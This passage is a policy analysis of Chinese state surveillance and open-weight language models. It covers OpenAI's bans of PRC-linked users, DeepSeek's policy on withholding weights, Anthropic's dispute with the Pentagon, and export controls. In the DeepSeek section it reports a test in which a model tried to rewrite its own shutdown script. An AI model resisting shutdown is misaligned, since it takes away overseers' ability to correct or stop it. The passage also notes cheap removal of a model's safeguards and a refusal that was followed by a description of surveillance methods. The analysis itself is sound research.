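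The upgrades follow a 2024 directive from Wang Xiaohong, the public security minister, who told police to move towards predictive policing. Local budgets are modest, with the 12 tenders ranging from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras and software to detect abnormal behaviour. Analysts estimate that the first generation of the network, built in the mid-2010s, cost 300 billion yuan. Some authorities keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage, because the new cameras can cost up to three times as much.

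### Vendors' own systems

Olcott's article names no open-weight model. Hikvision and iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech recognition, train their own models. Police buy these systems finished, often through distributors, and the usage policies of Meta, Google and OpenAI do not apply to them. A vendor could build an open-weight model into its product without telling the buyer, but the tenders do not show that this has happened.

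The best evidence about surveillance and the best evidence about open models mostly concern different systems. Olcott documents working video surveillance that runs on vendors' technology, while the DeepSeek evidence consists mainly of procurement notices, journal articles and pilots. Cheung and Lau write that police are building DeepSeek's multimodal abilities into video systems to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. But DeepSeek's R1 and V3 accept only text, so a separate vision model would have to describe the footage first. Without open models, a police force with Hikvision cameras could probably keep searching its video much as before, but it would lose more of its capacity to read documents.

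The Australian Strategic Policy Institute in December 2025 and the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2026 both reported limits in how language models handle China's minority languages. These limits probably exist because developers have far less Uyghur or Tibetan text to train on than Chinese. They give some protection to people the state watches especially closely, but this may not last, because the state is funding its own models for these languages, and providers outside China have no control over those models.

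### Whether cheap models spread surveillance abroad

Any government can download Qwen or DeepSeek for free, but this saves little on video surveillance, where most of the money goes on cameras, servers and installation. Yaodu paid about 5,000 yuan per camera for its system, and a free language model would not have saved it much. Critics fear that free models will spread Chinese-style surveillance, but their argument is weak for video. Hikvision, which sells complete systems in many countries, is probably a more important route.

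The argument is stronger for text. A security service that already intercepts messages may lack the staff to read them, and a model running on a few computers could translate, summarise and sort them. This would help a small, poor state more than China, which can afford to hire officers and vendors. However, such a state could do the same with an American model, since OpenAI and Google also release weights under Apache 2.0.

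There is little evidence that this has happened. The House committees found that Airbnb used customised Qwen models for customer support, on machines in the United States. They also relayed public reports that someone had used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. Neither case involved a government watching its critics, but the committees were investigating American businesses and would not have come across a foreign police force's use of the models. It is reasonable to predict more surveillance of text abroad, but nobody has shown how much of it depends on Chinese models.

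### DeepSeek's policy on withholding weights

A provider can control an open-weight model only before releasing it. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will withhold weights. The company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in a given area of risk | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
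|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Written evidence that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

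DeepSeek will test models without the filters it uses on its hosted service, because the download does not include them. Concordia AI, an organisation that evaluates AI safety, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

DeepSeek's risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Surveillance is not among them. The closest is manipulation, which concerns persuading and deceiving people rather than watching them. A model that was unusually good at sorting police files could therefore be in the lowest tier in all four areas.

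Even a company that wanted to add surveillance to the list would find it difficult, because a test for it would measure abilities that every customer wants. The tiers also depend on what rivals have released, so if a rival releases a stronger model, DeepSeek can release one that it would previously have examined more closely. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid adding to existing risks, but it sets no fixed limit.

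### Whether Beijing may restrict open releases

The Chinese government could stop the releases itself, but for now it mostly encourages them. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". In November, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, praised the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the world's largest open model by parameter count, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Meinhardt and Nong caution in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) that state support, which has played a substantial part in the growth of Chinese open models, is not guaranteed to continue.

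In the early summer of 2026, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted for export. Companies would have to register before exporting them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a post from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said that the two companies had already registered and received permission for open releases.

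The draft would treat hosted models and weights differently. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a Chinese model through a website or app, but the controls would cover transferring the technology or installing it on servers abroad. The ministries would also ban exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

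In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks cyberattacks are more likely than dissent to prompt a crackdown. He believes officials are confident that they control the domestic internet, where people must verify their identity to reach a large audience. They also know that developers build some political discipline into the weights. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, likewise says Beijing might come to see open models as too dangerous because of cyber and biological risks.

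Export controls of this kind could slow the spread of the newest models to foreign governments but could not recall weights already downloaded. They would not protect people in China, because a ministry in Beijing could still get a closed model from its maker. If the ministry used the maker's hosted service, the company able to see its requests would answer to the Chinese state.

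## What provider policing can still achieve

American providers still see some of the work of Chinese security bodies, because officials and contractors use ChatGPT even though OpenAI does not allow access from China. Many connect through a VPN, which hides their location. Since February 2025, OpenAI has published several cases in which it banned such users.

### Three cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users probably worked from China and were developing a social media monitoring tool they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to sales pitches they wrote with ChatGPT, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed the results to the Chinese authorities. They also had ChatGPT proofread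 claims that the results had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

One account used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model that appeared most often in that code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, run through Ollama, a program for running models locally. OpenAI reports no refusal in this case and saw no sign that the tool ever ran on OpenAI's models. It banned the accounts, which ended ChatGPT's help with debugging but could not affect a copy of Llama on someone else's machine. OpenAI does not know whether anyone used the tool.

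The users described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) mostly wanted documents. One asked for project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officers when people in that category, which the user did not define, were travelling.

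Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT refused. Other users wanted to know who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which did not include the answers. OpenAI banned all of these users but could not establish whether a Chinese government body had used either monitoring system. It cautions that it saw individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it, so the cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

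ChatGPT did refuse in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The case mainly concerns a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion under false identities. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The plan included hostile comments on social media and complaints from invented foreign residents to politicians. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user came back and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

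OpenAI's investigators found posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv that used a hashtag from the status report, so the campaign apparently went ahead. Few people noticed it. The related YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

The same user's other reports are closer to surveillance. They describe hundreds of staff across China who profiled and harassed dissidents. According to one report, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model. OpenAI banned the user's account and matched some of the harassment to real posts, but could not confirm that the teams had used these models or verify many of the other claims. Officials reporting on their own unit also have a reason to exaggerate.

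Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the Takaichi campaign had probably used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's own report concludes only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The staff may have written the plan themselves.

### When a refusal matters

Whether a refusal prevents anything depends on what the user can do instead. Suppose that a task is worth V to a police bureau if it uses the model that refuses, and S if it uses the best substitute, and that switching costs C. The refusal then costs the bureau

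(V − S) + C,

as long as S is greater than C. If S is smaller than C, the substitute is not worth the trouble, and the bureau drops the task and loses all of V. The substitute can be another model, a vendor's product or an officer who does the work by hand.

Switching is probably easy for a user in China, who needs a VPN to reach ChatGPT and can lose the account at any time. In the Qianyue code, replacing Llama with Qwen might have required little more than changing the model's name. The gap in quality, V − S, varies more between tasks. Nobody seems to have measured it for surveillance, so the table gives rough estimates.

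| Task | Likely gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting posts, summarising reports, extracting names | Small | The Qianyue developers apparently thought a model with 8 billion weights was good enough |
| Writing proposals and status reports | Small | Any recent model can do it, and so can an official |
| Searching video | Small or none | Vendors sell finished systems |
| Writing and debugging monitoring software | Moderate | The strongest models make fewer mistakes in long programs, but Chinese open models also code well |
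| Reading Uyghur or Tibetan | Possibly large, for now | Developers have little text in these languages to train on |
| Finding the person behind a pseudonym | Possibly large | The model has to search widely and weigh many weak clues |

China's state-funded Uyghur and Tibetan models are meant to monitor what people say online, according to The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025). The decision to fund them suggests officials were not satisfied with the models they had.

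The best evidence on identifying people behind pseudonyms comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an agent with internet access that identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their profiles and comments, work that would take a human investigator hours. In tests on fixed sets of accounts, methods based on language models found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches. At the highest rate, a search covering 1,000 accounts that each have a true match would produce about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones.

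Losing access to a strong hosted model might therefore hinder a security service that wanted to identify its anonymous critics. But Lermen and colleagues' main comparison is with older methods, so it doesn't show how much worse a downloadable model would do.

In the Qianyue case, the developer used ChatGPT to build the tool and Llama to run it. A strong model is most useful while the tool is being built, when a subtle bug can hold up the whole project. Once the code works, a small model can do the daily reading, so banning the developer from the strong model no longer stops the tool.

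Refusals are also less consistent than the Takaichi case suggests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied with 44% of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship, the lowest rate for any category in the study. In one answer, it declined to help suppress dissidents and then described how a government could combine facial recognition, phone records and social media to identify protest organisers. Much of that description is general enough to appear in a newspaper, so it probably gave little practical help, but the refusal achieved nothing because ChatGPT answered anyway.

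Some Chinese operators still prefer ChatGPT to free Chinese models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. OpenAI could not tell why they chose an American model. They mostly produced English comments and cartoons, so they may have wanted better English or images. They also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. It wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but did not suggest how to collect it.

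### Whether bans are futile

William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because Chinese and American scientists work together too closely. He was talking about access to AI research in general rather than usage policies. Cheung called licence bans on military use "paper tigers" because nobody can enforce them, but he called for stronger oversight rather than concluding that companies should give up.

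Bans are largely ineffective for downloaded weights, because a provider can rarely enforce a licence against a foreign state body, and Chinese agencies can choose good models that come without bans. On hosted models, a ban can at least deny the user the model's help, although losing it may matter little. The user in the Takaichi case paused for about two weeks after the refusal, but nobody knows whether the refusal delayed the campaign. Social media companies may have hindered the campaign more by removing almost 200 of its accounts within days, according to the user's own count.

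A stronger argument for provider policing is that it exposes misuse. The public knows about the proposed Uyghur warning system because someone asked ChatGPT to help write the proposal. The reports in the Takaichi case mentioned more than 100 tactics, including thousands of false complaints meant to get a dissident's X account restricted. OpenAI linked the activity to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence network that Meta had already attributed to people associated with law enforcement. Dissidents and social media companies can use these details to recognise an attack.

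Publicity may also lead operators to keep sensitive work on local models. Axios asked whether they would change their tactics after OpenAI's report. OpenAI had been publishing such cases for eight months when the Takaichi user asked for help, so at least one official was not deterred. But CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that the evidence came from a single account. If that person had been more careful, OpenAI would have learned nothing about the operation. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and uses them to promote what it calls "democratic AI", so the reports do not show how much it misses.

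A company may also want to avoid complicity, whatever effect that has on the user. An engineer can reasonably refuse to help track Uyghur travellers even if a colleague will do it instead. The best objection is that refusing protects the engineer's conscience but not the travellers. A company's commitment to refuse such work is easier to take seriously when the company loses money by keeping it.

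### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, kept two of its usage restrictions against its own government's demands, at considerable cost. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for defence work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

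Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Any rule that forbids only unlawful use has this weakness, whether the government is American or Chinese. But Anthropic's own rule protected only Americans from mass surveillance, so it depended partly on nationality, as did Meta's exception for US defence.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" and gave it three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth directed the department to label the company a supply chain risk, a category for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. The two had reportedly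 agreed on safeguards, which Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed as "safety theater".

Claude's weights are not public, but Anthropic had little more control over the Pentagon's copy than Meta has over a downloaded copy of Llama. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it could not see the requests, change the model or shut it down. The district court called the usage limit "purely contractual". Anthropic's remaining leverage was the contract and the Pentagon's wish for newer models. Claude's training could also lead it to refuse a request, and the appeals court noted in a related case that it had done so more than once with government users.

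The two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though it accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion, a supply chain risk label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's opinions.

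On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

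Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute objected that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Elected governments are accountable to voters in a way that Anthropic is not, and replacing a supplier during a war is hard. But the Pentagon could switch to another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), supported Anthropic in court and pointed to the wide range of data that the Pentagon and other agencies already collect. AI can search such data on a scale that lawmakers may not have expected, so a contractual limit can be useful until the law addresses these searches.

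Nobody has shown that the refusal prevented any surveillance, and it may not have, because other vendors were available. But the government was less willing to do without Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model, which has advanced cybersecurity skills. In April, officials were discussing the model with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A provider can insist on its terms more easily when its competitors have nothing as good.

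### Withholding powerful weights

Some people conclude that companies should not release their most capable weights at all, because a release is permanent. The usual reply is that Chinese models will fill the gap, and in some areas they nearly have. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee added that users could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

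A five-month delay can still be valuable if software companies use it to fix their products, which may protect some dissidents from phone hacking. Chinese developers could extend the delay by also withholding weights, as DeepSeek says it may do for models with certain dangerous abilities.

Withholding new models is much less useful against text monitoring. The developers of the Qianyue tool chose a small model that Meta had released in July 2024, and withholding later models would not take it out of use. A general halt to releases would also deprive hospitals and newspapers of models they can run privately.

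### Controls outside the model

Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models, but they have little effect on the use of small ones. As a rough estimate, a model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token, so a 50-token post takes about 800 billion. A graphics card that sustains 30 trillion operations per second could process about 37 posts per second, or more than 3 million a day. Generating answers would slow it down, but a provincial police force would not need many cards.

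American controls have not stopped Zhipu either. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to it, but the US standards agency NIST still judged Zhipu's new model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. The company might have moved faster without the restrictions.

Companies that sell surveillance systems are easier to identify than people who download a file, and those with customers abroad have more to lose. The Strategist recommends restricting exports of surveillance technology and requiring human-rights checks on suppliers, especially those that sell tools for analysing public opinion. Sanctions have less effect inside China. The United States added Hikvision to the Entity List in 2019, but the company still sells AI cameras to Chinese police. A small developer like the one behind Qianyue may not need American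 suppliers, but it needs posts from X and Facebook. Those companies could do more to obstruct it by blocking mass collection of their users' posts.

Cloud companies can refuse to rent machines for surveillance. This might affect private contractors and poorer governments, but it would not affect a PLA unit or police bureau with its own servers.

Democratic governments can also set conditions on what they buy. The Strategist recommends that they exclude models that are opaque or politically filtered. A city could go further and forbid its police to use any purchased system to monitor peaceful protest. The ban would apply whichever model the supplier had used, even one with a permissive licence, and the city could inspect the system's records. The ban would work only where a court, council or auditor can make the police comply.
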